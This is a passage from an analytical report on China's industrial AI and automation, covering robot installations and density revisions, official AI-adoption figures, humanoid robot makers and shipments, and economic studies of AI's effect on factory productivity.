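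Companies also influence the state. Singer and Sheehan recount that the CAC's first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, required training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Scholars proposed changes, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version that July was much softer. China was trying to catch up with ChatGPT and revive a weak economy at the time, which gave the companies more leverage than they had during the crackdown.

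The two readings fit different parts of the sector. The state plainly directs political content, in the private three-quarters of the register as well as the state-linked quarter, because every public service needs the regulator's acceptance. Developers seem to have had wide freedom to choose which products to build, even with state shareholders.

State purchases probably give the government less influence over the leading model developers than over small firms in places like Ningxia. Asia Society reports that text and general-assistant services earn little in China, and that Chinese developers increasingly rely on foreign customers for growth. If state bodies were buying enough to steer these companies through orders alone, the companies should be earning much more in China.

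## How much AI and automation is there in Chinese factories?

Reports on Chinese industry often lump together industrial robots, machine-learning software and large AI models, although a plant can have any one of them without the others. Industrial robots on car production lines usually repeat paths that engineers programmed, and many use no AI. The older kind of machine-learning software does one narrow job learned from examples, such as spotting scratches in photographs or predicting when a pump will fail. Large models, and the agents that developers build on them, can work with text, drawings and sensor readings together and plan several steps of a task.

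### Robots by the hundred thousand

The standard source on robots is World Robotics, a yearly survey by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body that represents robot makers and research institutes. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which presents the 2026 edition, Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total. The United States came second with almost 38,500, about a ninth as many, followed by Japan with 36,219.

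Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) gives the figures for the three industries that buy the most:

| Industry | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics | 96,400 | +16% |
| Automotive | 78,900 | +38% |
| Metal and machinery | 78,700 | +44% |
| All other uses | about 100,000 | roughly none |
| Total | 354,000 | +20% |

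The row for all other uses was calculated by subtraction. The growth rates imply that the three big buyers installed about 195,000 of the 295,000 robots installed in China in 2024, which leaves about 100,000 for everyone else, the same as in 2025. Almost all of the growth in 2025 therefore came from industries that already had many robots. Installations in the food and drink industry fell by 37% after rising 86% the year before, according to China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026), while the paper industry bought 15% more. In Xinhua's *China rising as global robotics powerhouse, industry leader says* (2026), Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, named logistics, food, textiles and paper as sectors with room to grow.

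Chinese robot makers supplied 195,000 of the 354,000 robots, or 55%, down from 57% in 2024. They sold 15% more robots than the year before, but foreign suppliers sold 27% more, which China Daily attributed to strong demand for high-end uses. The drop follows a decade of gains, and Chinese brands have outsold foreign ones at home since 2024. But it is a small setback for replacing foreign equipment with Chinese, a goal that dates back to Made in China 2025.

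The IFR does not report how many of these machines use AI. It expects machine vision and easier programming to open up new uses for robots, but its installation figures measure automation. The national stock includes both a robot that has repeated the same weld since 2015 and one that uses machine vision.

### 470 or 166 robots per 10,000 workers?

A country with many factories will buy many robots, so analysts also look at robot density, the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing employees. In spring 2026 the IFR published a figure of 166 for China in 2024, which ranked it 22nd in the world. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) had ranked China third, behind South Korea and Singapore, with a density of 470 in 2023.

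The revision came from a change in the IFR's estimate of the number of workers, not a fall in the number of robots. The IFR cited updated data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. Michael had already spotted the problem in *China's Robot Density is Overstated* by running the calculation backwards. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so a density of 470 per 10,000 workers implies a manufacturing workforce of only 37 million. That is close to the Chinese statistical yearbook's figure for employees of "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy that excludes private companies and rural ones. The 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million people working for themselves. With 105 million workers, the density is 167 per 10,000.

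The match between 167 and the IFR's 166 is partly luck, because the two figures are for different years. China had around 2 million robots at the end of 2024, so a density of 166 per 10,000 workers implies about 120 million workers. The IFR therefore seems to have counted the self-employed as well. Its American figure fits a count of employees only, so a like-for-like comparison would use China's 105 million employees and give a density of about 190.

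China's 166 robots per 10,000 workers is well below the density of its main industrial rivals. For 2024 the IFR gives 1,220 in South Korea, 449 in Germany, 446 in Japan and 307 in the United States. The unrevised figure of 470 is not suitable for comparing China with other countries or with itself over time. On the revised basis, Chinese density rose by 17% in a year.

Jeff Burnstein, the president of the American automation association A3, told The Robot Report that at this pace China would probably advance quickly. A rough calculation supports this. With 120 million workers, China would need about 3.7 million robots to match the American density of 2024. That is 1.7 million more than it had, or almost five years of installations at the 2025 rate if no robots wore out. American density would also have changed by then. China has by far the largest robot market in the world, but it still has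 fewer robots per factory worker than the United States.

### What does "over 30%" count?

No organisation tracks AI adoption the way the IFR tracks robots, and most of the national figures come from the Chinese government or its research institutes. Officials most often say that more than 30% of manufacturing firms above designated size had adopted AI by mid-2026. Wang Weiming, MIIT's chief engineer, announced this figure on 20 July, according to Yicai's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Yicai also reported, another MIIT official, Gan Xiaobin, had given the same percentage for *industrial* firms above designated size, a wider group that includes mines and power companies.

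Neither report defines adoption, so a single trial may count. The same may be true of the 80% figure that the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng gave that month for "key industries".

A state research centre for industrial information security published more detail in September 2026. *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (马 and 汪, 2026) reports that AI adoption in "key scenarios" in manufacturing had reached 34.2% in the first half of the year, up 5.5 percentage points, but does not explain whether this is a share of firms or of scenarios. It also reports that only 10.6% of manufacturers above designated size use large models to change how they work.

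Basic digital technology is much more common. MIIT's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), found that 89.6% of major industrial firms had made digital upgrades by December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026). An upgrade can be as simple as putting production records on a computer.

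| What firms have | Share | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Digital upgrades of some kind | 89.6% of major industrial firms | CAICT |
| Digital tools in research and design | 86.3% of firms | State research centre |
| Digital tools in production | 69.5% of firms | State research centre |
| AI of any kind | Over 30% of manufacturers above designated size | MIIT |
| Large models | 10.6% of manufacturers above designated size | State research centre |

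If the last two rows use similar definitions, about a third of the manufacturers that use AI use large models, and the rest rely on the older software. Much of the adoption that officials now report under AI Plus would then consist of techniques that predate ChatGPT. Those techniques can still be useful to factories, for example in inspection cameras, but the 30% would be a poor measure of how quickly China is spreading the technology that American companies are spending so much to develop.

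### Mostly inspection

CAICT's *工业智能创新发展报告* (2026) puts the share of scenarios using AI at 45% and even 70% in leading companies. It adds that AI is used mostly for local tasks, such as checking quality and predicting process results, and has not yet changed how the companies manufacture.

In *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*, Weiqing Zhu (2026) of the consultancy Sinolytics used other CAICT data to compare departments within firms. Production accounted for 25.9% of AI applications in 2025, up from 19.9% a year earlier. Research and marketing each had a higher share, which broadly fits MIIT's advice to leave production until later.

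Inspection is an easy place to start because the software can run alongside the production line without controlling it. If it fails, workers can go back to checking by eye. CAICT gives several reasons why letting AI change a furnace setting is harder. Most industrial AI finds correlations in past data without modeling the physics behind them, so it can be unstable and its advice hard to explain. Factories also have machines of very different ages, with closed control systems and incompatible data formats, and much of the data they collect is unfit for training a model. Managers also worry about who would be liable when a machine's decision causes an accident.

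Zhu likewise found that firms' main difficulties are now choosing a suitable task, preparing the data, building the application and measuring its benefits, rather than getting access to models.

### Panels, bins and air conditioners

BOE, a large display-panel maker, shows what the older software can do when a company connects it to the rest of the plant. Each production line used to need 36 engineers a day, in three shifts, to look for defects, and each engineer took months to train. By the time they found a fault, the panel had often moved on to later stages and had to be sent back for rework.

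BOE trained image-recognition software to locate and classify more than a hundred types of defect on one large panel. The system then compares each defect with the panel's production history and the settings of the machines it passed through to find the likely cause. It sends that cause to the process controls, which adjust the settings, and BOE turns past cases into rules for future ones. CAICT reports that line efficiency rose by 56%, defects fell by 75%, and the number of inspection and repair workers fell by more than 60%.

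CAICT does not explain who measured these results or over what period. A 75% fall in defects could mean a fall from 4% to 1% or from 0.4% to 0.1%, and the first is worth far more. The report gives the system's accuracy as 96% without separating missed defects from false alarms, the two errors that MIIT asks firms to track in its guide.

JAKA Robotics, a Chinese robot maker, has developed a robot that picks items out of bins. Ordinary robots do this badly because they follow a fixed path and need each part to be in the same place every time. JAKA's robot identifies the item, chooses where to grip it and sets it down on its own. Li Zhipeng, the company's head of solutions, told Xinhua that the time per bin at a car-headlight factory fell from 105 seconds to 28 after the company refined the system on site.

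Both numbers come from the seller, and the 105 seconds seems to be the same system's time before the refinements. They measure how much JAKA improved its product, but not whether it is faster or cheaper than the worker who did the job before. Li's other claim, that setting up the system for a new task now takes 57 days instead of 12 months, may matter more for the spread of AI. Engineers' time is a large part of the cost of fitting AI to a factory, so if other customers see a similar reduction, firms that could never have paid for a year of work could buy these systems.

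TCL built AI into its new air-conditioner complex in Guangzhou from the start. China Daily's *AI boosts China's smart manufacturing pivot* (2026) describes 32,000 sensors, more than 2,000 AI agents and an unmanned line that makes a unit every seven seconds, though the photograph at the top of the article shows staff at work in the workshop. Infrared sensors check for leaking refrigerant, and special lighting helps cameras find tiny flaws. Because the plant is new, it has no earlier results for comparison. It is expected to make about 4 million units in 2026, half of what it was designed for.

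TCL's agents also show how loosely the word "agent" is now used. MIIT's target for all of China is 1,000 "high-level" industrial agents by 2027, and TCL already reports twice that many agents at one site. Some of them are probably what engineers would once have called monitoring software.

### What would a factory do with an agent?

CAICT gives an imagined example of a more demanding use, set in a petrochemical plant. A dispatcher asks the agent, in ordinary language, how to run the plant on the least energy for the next four hours while keeping the product within its quality limits. The agent interprets the request, splits it into two jobs, forecasting energy use and finding the best control settings, and then proposes several sets of settings. A digital twin, a simulation of the plant that runs on live data, tests each set against the chemistry of the reactions and the safety limits. An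 engineer approves the best one, and the control system applies it. The agent then compares the result with the forecast and adjusts its next proposal.

This division of work addresses the weakness CAICT sees in most industrial AI. The language model interprets the request, but a physics-based simulation must confirm the answer before anything in the plant changes. The engineer's approval is also a safeguard that MIIT left out of its instructions for steelworks.

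Real agents in Chinese factories seem to do less so far. Black Lake Technologies, an industrial software company, showed more than ten agents for quotations, engineering, scheduling and order tracking at the Shanghai industry fair in October 2026. According to Xinhua, they share information about each order, so a change at one stage alters the plans for the next. The agents mostly do office and planning jobs, close to where MIIT's guide tells firms to start.

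In its discussion of industrial agents, CAICT names only foreign companies, among them Siemens, SAP, IBM and Amazon. The Chinese companies in the report mostly appear as examples of inspection, process control and flexible production. The carmaker SAIC-GM-Wuling, for example, split its assembly line into 78 "smart islands" and uses software to direct driverless carts between them. This lets it build 24 different models in one factory and finish a car every 24 seconds. CAICT chose its examples to illustrate trends and did not survey the market, so they can't prove that Chinese firms are behind in agents. They do suggest that a Chinese state institute found good examples more easily abroad.

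### Large firms and small ones

BOE, TCL and SAIC-GM-Wuling are all very large companies, and size makes AI much easier to justify. Connecting cameras, data and software costs roughly the same whether a plant has two inspectors or twenty. If the work costs 1.5 million yuan and an inspector costs 100,000 yuan a year, a plant that no longer needs 20 inspectors gets its money back in nine months. A plant that no longer needs two gets it back in seven and a half years, and the product may have changed by then. The small plant also has fewer pictures of faulty parts for training the software.

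This gap is hard to see in the official figures. The 30% and the 10.6% both leave out manufacturers below designated size, which are the least likely to use AI, and they count a supplier just above the size threshold the same as BOE. Including the small firms would probably bring the share of firms using AI below 30%. The share of output from firms that use AI could be above 30%, because the biggest firms adopt first and produce the most.

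In 2026 the Hefei office of the National Bureau of Statistics surveyed 200 large, medium and small manufacturers in the city, the capital of Anhui province. 魏敏 (2026), in *智赋制造 提质升级*, reports that 44% had cut costs with AI, by 7.1% on average. Conditions for AI are favourable in Hefei, which is home to the AI company iFlytek and spent nearly 2.2 billion yuan on AI policies between 2021 and 2025. Anhui also ranks fifth in the country for AI in key manufacturing scenarios, according to 马 and 汪. The firms estimated their own savings, and 魏敏 does not separate the small firms from the large, so a few big companies could account for much of the benefit.

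Wenzhou, a city on the coast of Zhejiang known for its many private firms, has tried to help small companies directly. 朱晓波's *绿电筑基 数智乘风* (2026) describes a public platform with more than a hundred general and industry models. Firms pay according to how much they use the models and do not need to buy their own computing equipment. The city set up the platform because small firms found AI expensive and technically difficult. It makes the models cheaper for Wenzhou's makers of shoes, valves and spectacles, but does not reduce what they pay for sensors and installation.

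## Can humanoid robots do useful factory work yet?

Humanoid robots can move boxes, sort parts and do simple inspections in some factories, but mostly in trials and more slowly than people. Ordinary industrial robots already do many of the jobs in which the same part arrives in the same place every time. Humanoid makers hope to sell machines for work in which objects and tasks vary and the workplace is built for people.

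### What the job requires

A robot that moves metal brackets from a bin to an assembly line has to find one bracket among many, judge its distance and angle, and plan a movement that doesn't hit the side of the bin. It then has to grip the bracket firmly without bending it. If the bracket slips, the robot has to notice and try again.

An ordinary robot arm that follows a fixed path avoids most of these problems. It also has fewer joints than a humanoid, chosen for one task, so it is easier to control, faster and more reliable, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

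A language model can help a robot interpret an instruction, but it learned from text, which contains very little about how hard to squeeze a bracket. Chen told the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia that a robot on a production line has to measure distances precisely, predict how objects will move and avoid hazards in real time. He thinks this needs models that go well beyond language.

Many developers use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Google DeepMind originated the approach. According to MERICS's *Embodied AI*, Chinese teams are making progress in particular areas but still lack a strong general model. Galbot, for example, has separate models for gripping, navigation and shop work. A robot that learns a task at one workstation may fail at another because the lighting, surface or angle is different.

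### Teaching by demonstration and simulation

Developers get much of their training data by having people operate the robots. A trainer wears a headset that shows the robot's view and holds controllers that turn hand movements into robot movements. The system records the camera images and data such as the robot's joint angles, and the model learns to predict the trainer's next movement from the images.

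Trainers at Leju Robotics' centre change the lighting, put obstacles in front of a cup or swap its contents so that the robot learns to cope with variety. They also keep recordings of the robot dropping the cup, because it has to learn to recognise mistakes (China Daily, 2026).

Training the robots is slow. At a training centre in Liuzhou, a car-making city in the southern region of Guangxi, a novice might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, while an experienced trainer needed about 50, according to *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*, a Reuters investigation republished by SigmaLive.

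Simulation is cheaper because a virtual robot can practise thousands of times without breaking anything. Unitree trains its robots in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many movements and keeps those that score well. Galbot has built a large set of simulated hand grasps. But simulators tend to reproduce balance and walking better than the friction and softness of real objects, which helps explain why a robot that can do a backflip may struggle to fit a nut onto a bolt.

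The shortage of real data is severe. Poe Zhao, an analyst, told Reuters that the industry has about 500,000 hours of good training data and needs 100 million, though these are industry estimates and nobody knows how much would be enough. China had opened more than 70 robot training grounds by the end of June 2026 and had over 40 more planned or under construction, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). If 70 sites each ran 100 robots for 2,000 hours a year and every hour were usable, recording 100 million hours would take about seven years.

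Better models may reduce the need for training data. Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that developers are combining VLA models with world models, which predict how a scene will change as the robot moves. It expects such systems to adapt to new tasks with few or no examples.

### UBTECH and Liuzhou

Chen and Rithmire's main example of the diffusion-forward strategy is UBTECH, a robot maker based in Shenzhen. According to the HBS AI Institute, the Liuzhou government invested 200 million yuan in the company to bring it into the city's automotive supply chains. UBTECH also benefited from land grants, nearby suppliers and industrial customers. It had 4,091 patent filings, in areas ranging from power systems to AI perception, and spent an average of 62.4% of its revenue on research and development.

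UBTECH's Liuzhou plant reportedly built its first Walker S2, a full-size factory humanoid, in June 2025 and its thousandth in December. Its clients include the local carmaker Dongfeng Liuzhou Motor, as well as BYD, Geely and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, according to Rocking Robots.

Public bodies were customers too. In October 2025 UBTECH won an $18 million tender from the Guangxi government to equip the Liuzhou training centre. The centre is supposed to sell its data to factories, but three of its staff told Reuters that it depends on subsidies and has no clear path to profit. A data-collection centre in Zigong placed another 159 million yuan of orders with UBTECH. In the last quarter of 2025, the company won contracts worth at least $123 million to supply state-owned enterprises, slightly more than its humanoid revenue for the whole year.

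Sales since then have been less impressive than the growth rates suggest. The figures below come from *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) and *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (Gasgoo, 2026).

| UBTECH's full-size humanoids | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 1,079 | 921 |
| Revenue | About 820 million yuan | 590 million yuan |
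| Revenue per robot | About 760,000 yuan | About 640,000 yuan |

UBTECH reported that unit sales in the first half of 2026 rose by 1,946.7% from a year earlier, which implies that it sold only 45 robots in the first half of 2025 and therefore about 1,034 in the second half. If the company counted the same products in both reports, sales then fell by about a tenth in the first half of 2026. Customers may take more deliveries late in the year, which could explain the fall, but the figures do not show steady growth in demand.

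UBTECH spent 303 million yuan on research in the first half of 2026, up 38.9% from a year earlier. That was about 24% of revenue, below the 62.4% average, because revenue had doubled. The company still lost 339 million yuan.

At the end of 2025, UBTECH could build more than 6,000 full-size humanoids a year. On 12 September 2026 it opened a factory in Liuzhou with a stated capacity of over 10,000, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH lance une usine de 10 000 robots humanoïdes* (2026). Counterpoint Research reports that UBTECH has raised its 2026 shipment forecast for the Walker S series to 5,000. To meet that forecast, the company would have to ship at least 4,000 robots in the second half of the year, over four times as many as in the first.

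UBTECH is also selling robots for use outside factories. Its recent overseas orders, worth over 50 million yuan, included a service humanoid and a lifelike companion robot, according to Gasgoo's *UBTECH Steps Up Overseas Push, Secures Over 50 Million Yuan* (2026).

### How fast do they work?

In January 2026 Michael Tam, UBTECH's chief brand officer, said that the company's Walker S2 robot was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only in some tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control (*Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, Irish Times, 2026). By about June the company put the figure at around 80% for box stacking and package sorting, Liu and He reported for CNN in *China's humanoid robots have captivated the world*. UBTECH had earlier set 2027 as its target date for reaching 80%, according to MERICS's *UBTech*.

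Both figures come from the seller and no published test supports them, though such rapid progress is possible. A staff member at the Liuzhou training centre, which uses UBTECH's robots, told Reuters that the robots did simple tasks at about 20% of a person's speed or output. Robots in training may well be slower than robots tuned for one job. In August Wang Xingxing, the head of Unitree, said that his company's robots were still less efficient than workers and needed retraining for every new task, according to Fortune (2026).

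Reliability matters as much as speed. Galbot has put wheeled humanoids in pharmacies in more than two dozen Chinese cities, where they pick medicines from shelves. The company says its robots take about a minute per item and succeed over 95% of the time, but it has not timed them against pharmacists. Pharmacy staff can deal with the occasional failed grasp. A robot with a 95% chance of success at each step would finish a ten-step factory job without a mistake only about 60% of the time, and someone would have to stand by unless it could correct its own errors.

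Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker, estimated that a humanoid would be worth buying at about 160,000 yuan, because a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and firms want their money back within two years. MERICS puts the average price of an industrial humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. At 400,000 yuan, a robot that fully replaced one worker would pay for itself in five years. At half the worker's output, it would take ten years, or five if it worked two shifts. These calculations leave out repairs, electricity and supervision.

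Robots are getting cheaper. The American bank Morgan Stanley estimated that the average Chinese humanoid cost $46,000 in 2025, or about 310,000 yuan, and expects the price to fall 15% in 2026, according to *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026). Small models sell for under $6,000 but are mostly for research and shows. In a Morgan Stanley survey of Chinese companies, 62% said they were likely to adopt humanoids within three years, but 92% wanted prices below 200,000 yuan first (The Next Web, 2026). Only 23% were satisfied with current products, and about 10% were evaluating or testing them.

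### How many has China shipped?

China had more than 140 humanoid developers and over 330 models in 2025. One industry report counted 14,400 Chinese humanoids shipped that year, or 84.7% of the world total. Other counts of world shipments range from 13,000 to 20,000. Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ even more.

| Who counted, first half of 2026 | Humanoids shipped |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
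| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide, over 19,000 of them from China |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 by Chinese makers alone |
| National humanoid industry group | Over 40,000 by China, or 97% of the world total |

TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports the IDC figures, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports those from Smart Analytics and the Alliance. The two highest numbers come from Chinese industry bodies, and 廖 notes that the industry group did not disclose its method.

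Differing definitions of a humanoid may explain much of the gap. UBTECH reported selling 16,123 humanoids of all kinds in the half-year, only 921 of them full-size. Counterpoint counts about a thousand for the company, so it evidently leaves out most of the others. Adding them to Counterpoint's total would give about 37,000, close to the industry group's figure. MIIT expects China to build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, while Counterpoint expects worldwide shipments of just over 50,000.

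### Who buys them?

Most humanoids go to stages, laboratories and training centres. Counterpoint estimates that entertainment, data production and research together took over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guide work took about 19%, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%. Manufacturing's share is growing. In 2025, performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of a larger count in IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026).

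About 2,900 of the 22,000 humanoid robots counted worldwide over six months, or 13 per cent, were for factories. At that pace, the total would be about 5,800 a year. Chinese factories alone installed 354,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025, roughly 60 times as many.

Rental firms are among the biggest customers for small humanoids. Chinese state media count more than 153,000 robot rental businesses, which supply robots to dance at exhibitions or help with marriage proposals. Ai Lin, who runs one in Hangzhou, told CNN that today's humanoids are "basically oversized toys" because they can't operate on their own. As the novelty has faded, the daily rate for a dancing robot has dropped from about $1,500 to between $440 and $600.

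National and local governments are another large group of buyers. Reuters reviewed nearly 1,000 completed tenders and found that state bodies spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. CNN's claim that the government accounts for the vast majority of demand looks too strong if it refers to the number of robots. At the 2025 average price, $230 million would buy about 5,000 robots, roughly a quarter of IDC's Chinese total, even if all of it went on humanoids. But the tender figures exclude the subsidies that some cities give to private buyers, and state bodies buy many of the expensive, full-size machines.

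### Orders and robots at work

Announced orders are a poor guide to the number of robots in use, because they may be plans, options or trials. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up, reported about 1,000 orders in June 2026 but had made only a few hundred robots. Airbus agreed to buy Walker S2s for aircraft assembly and described the project as early concept testing. State Grid announced plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs, but did not make clear how much would go to humanoids.

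Even a delivered robot may not be in use. According to its listing prospectus, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025 and shipped 5,511. It recorded only 5,215 as sold because customers had not yet formally accepted some of those shipped. Most of the humanoids went to research and education, and industrial uses accounted for less than 10% of Unitree's sales.

Geely's Zeekr brand tested UBTECH's humanoid robots at a plant in Ningbo on sorting materials, moving boxes and handling parts, but Geely told Reuters that robot arms and automated vehicles still "handle all key tasks on the active assembly line." Xiaomi has already automated 91% of assembly at its Beijing car plant and is training humanoids to install nuts.

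Other companies have gone beyond single-robot trials. Counterpoint reports that AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, has deployed groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. The JAKA robot that cut the time per bin at a headlight factory is also a humanoid, though it moves on wheels. Both jobs involve repeatedly handling a limited range of objects, so a robot needs less general intelligence and may not need legs.

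### The planners' warning

In November 2025 the NDRC said that more than 150 companies were making humanoids, according to The Star's *Does China have a robot bubble?* (2025). The commission warned that too many "highly repetitive products" could reach the market before the technology was ready, leaving less money for research.

Government support is still growing. In June 2026 MIIT and the state-assets regulator told ten provinces to find at least 20 sites each where humanoids and AI systems could train in real conditions. Beijing E-Town offers robot firms free workspace, sales subsidies and data vouchers. A components supplier there, Lingyi iTech, wants to build 500,000 robots a year by 2030. That is about two-thirds of IDC's latest forecast of worldwide shipments that year, which already assumes about fortyfold growth from 2025.

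The leading companies are in better financial shape than smaller firms. Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The research firm TrendForce reported a sharp fall in funding for second-tier makers, and many founders and investors expect closures and mergers to begin in late 2026 or 2027.

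Common standards could speed that up. Robots differ so much in their hardware and software that one company's training data is often of little use to another. China is leading work on an international standard for humanoid datasets, according to IDC. If smaller developers could share data, they would not each have to pay trainers to record the same movements. MERICS suggests that the standards committee MIIT has set up for humanoids may also drive out weaker companies.

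### Another electric car industry, or a stall?

Chen expects humanoids to follow the same path as electric cars and solar panels if engineers solve the main technical problems over the next five to ten years. Chinese firms would then benefit from deep supply chains and fierce price competition, and exports would surge. Carmakers' suppliers already produce batteries, sensors and motors that robots can use. Robert Wu, an investor in Shanghai, argues that even overproduction has a purpose, because developers need many robots to collect the data that will make later ones useful.

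Wu's argument holds only for robots that collect data from useful work. A humanoid that performs the same dance at trade fairs produces little data about gripping car parts. Reuters noted that cars and solar panels, unlike humanoids, were mature industries when China expanded production.

The opposing forecast is that humanoids will stay in shows and narrow jobs because their hands are not good enough. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis told CNN that designers have to fit many parts into a space about the size of a human joint, where heat builds up. Robot hands are therefore expensive, break easily and wear out quickly. Larger factories and lower prices will not necessarily fix these problems, and better AI models can't make the hands more durable. The International Federation of Robotics doesn't expect mass adoption of general-purpose factory humanoids in the near or medium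 term.

The two forecasts differ mainly on timing, since Chen also regards hands and models as the bottleneck. A staff member in Liuzhou thought the robots might match people in two to three years. That is conceivable for stacking boxes, given the jump in UBTECH's own figures during 2026, but much less likely for fitting cables and small parts, which Chinese humanoids still do badly.

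## Does the strategy raise productivity?

China installs more factory robots than the rest of the world combined, and officials say that over 30% of its larger manufacturers use AI. A country can reach both figures without raising its total factor productivity (TFP), the output it gets from a given amount of machinery and labour. The AI Plus programme began in August 2025, too recently for good data on its results, so economists have studied firms that adopted AI earlier, older Chinese industrial policies and the productivity of the whole economy.

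### Why productivity can fall first

The most careful measurements come from the United States. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, worked with the Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about AI. Plant managers reported whether they used it in six kinds of work, such as quality control and sales forecasting, and which technologies they had, such as machine vision. About 23% of plants used AI in 2021. These systems predate ChatGPT, but much of the AI in Chinese factories is of the same kind.

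Plants that used more AI were less productive than similar plants that used less. Before the researchers adjusted for differences between plants, the relationship was the reverse, but plants with more AI also tended to be larger and have more machinery. After the adjustment, a plant that used much more AI than average (one standard deviation above the mean on the researchers' index) had TFP 1.33% lower than a similar plant with average use. The researchers also compared each firm's results in 2012 and 2017 in a separate set of about 55,000 firms, where the same difference in AI use was associated with a productivity loss of about 2%.

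They also made a third estimate, a loss of 44%, which applies to far fewer plants. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may differ from other firms in ways that surveys don't record. Economists try to correct for this with an instrument, something that makes firms more likely to adopt but affects their productivity in no other way. McElheran and colleagues used managers' answers on whether a lack of AI expertise had held their plant back. This measures the effect only on plants whose decision depended on having that expertise, about 3% of the sample. Most of them were behind on digitising their work, so they probably had poorer data for AI to learn from.

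The 44% figure depends on managers' opinions of their own plants and cannot be applied directly to China. But Chinese targets are most likely to affect plants on the margin of adopting. Wuxi, for example, has promised to transform every larger industrial firm, including those that would not have chosen to.

Adopting AI disrupts a factory in several ways. A system that tunes a production line by trial and error has to try bad settings before it finds good ones, and the line loses output while it does. McElheran and colleagues also found that after adopting AI, plants held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Plants at least 25 years old lost the most productivity. Roughly half of their loss is explained by the fact that many of them dropped routines that had worked, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures.

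Some firms recovered from the early losses. Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still in the data in 2021 had grown faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over those four years, while overall manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. Economists call this early loss and later gain a productivity J-curve. The later figures leave out firms that closed, so they understate the risk of adoption, and the researchers could not tell how long the average firm took to recover.

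A factory that produces 2% less than it used to for three years, and then 3% more, needs two years at the higher level to make up the loss. A Chinese factory that starts using AI in 2026 could still be losing output when MIIT's 2027 targets fall due, and a count of agents and datasets would not show the loss.

The loss was also smaller in plants that make a few products in a continuous flow, such as steelworks and refineries. Workshops that make small, varied batches to order may never collect enough similar examples to train a model. On this evidence, Nanjing Steel is more likely to benefit from AI than a small supplier of custom parts.

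### AI at Chinese listed companies

Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, studied more than 3,000 companies listed in China from 2016 to 2022. They suspected that the benefit of AI depends on how far other people have already adapted it to a firm's field. For example, drug companies that tried AI early often failed because biological data were scattered and simulation models were poor.

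To measure this "readiness", the researchers used a database of more than 50 million Chinese patent applications. Patent offices label each application with its technical fields, so the researchers could count how often a field such as metal casting appears together with AI. They scored every field from 0 to 1 and gave each firm the average score of the fields in which it held patents. They measured a firm's own AI capability from the AI-related words in its annual report, the AI assets in its accounts and the share of its job adverts that asked for AI skills.

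The researchers then used these measures to predict productivity a year later. AI was associated with lower productivity in fields with no readiness, and the relationship improved as readiness rose. Among firms with the same AI capability, those with a readiness of 1 had total factor productivity only 2% of a standard deviation higher than those with a readiness of 0.

Productive firms may be able to afford more AI, so Zeng and colleagues used local policy as an instrumental variable for AI adoption. They identified 1,343 Chinese policies that mentioned AI and counted how many each firm's province had accumulated by the end of the previous year. A firm in Guangdong, for example, might adopt AI because its province offered subsidies rather than because it had had a good year. The link between AI and productivity held, and the estimates became 10 to 20 times larger.

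Zeng and colleagues take this to mean that the true effect is larger than the simple comparison suggests. However, provinces that issue many AI policies may also help firms in other ways. The researchers found that the policies did not predict productivity at firms without AI staff or assets, which eases this concern. But AI subsidies go mainly to firms that present themselves as AI users, and the money could raise those firms' sales even if the AI had no effect.

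The gains came from progress in a firm's field as a whole, and firms that moved into AI-friendly fields saw no clear benefit. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise companies to wait until the technology suits their industry. AI Plus asks every sector to move at once, so if they are right, much of that effort would come too early. Their finding better supports the parts of MIIT's plan that build shared industrial datasets and models, which could make a whole field readier for AI.

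Jian, Lu and colleagues report much larger gains in *The sustainability payoff of AI*. They used 68,903 yearly records of listed Chinese companies from 2011 to 2023 and a difference-in-differences method, which compares how firms changed after adopting AI with how other firms changed over the same period. They found that AI raised TFP by about 11%, or about 17% when they used an instrumental variable.

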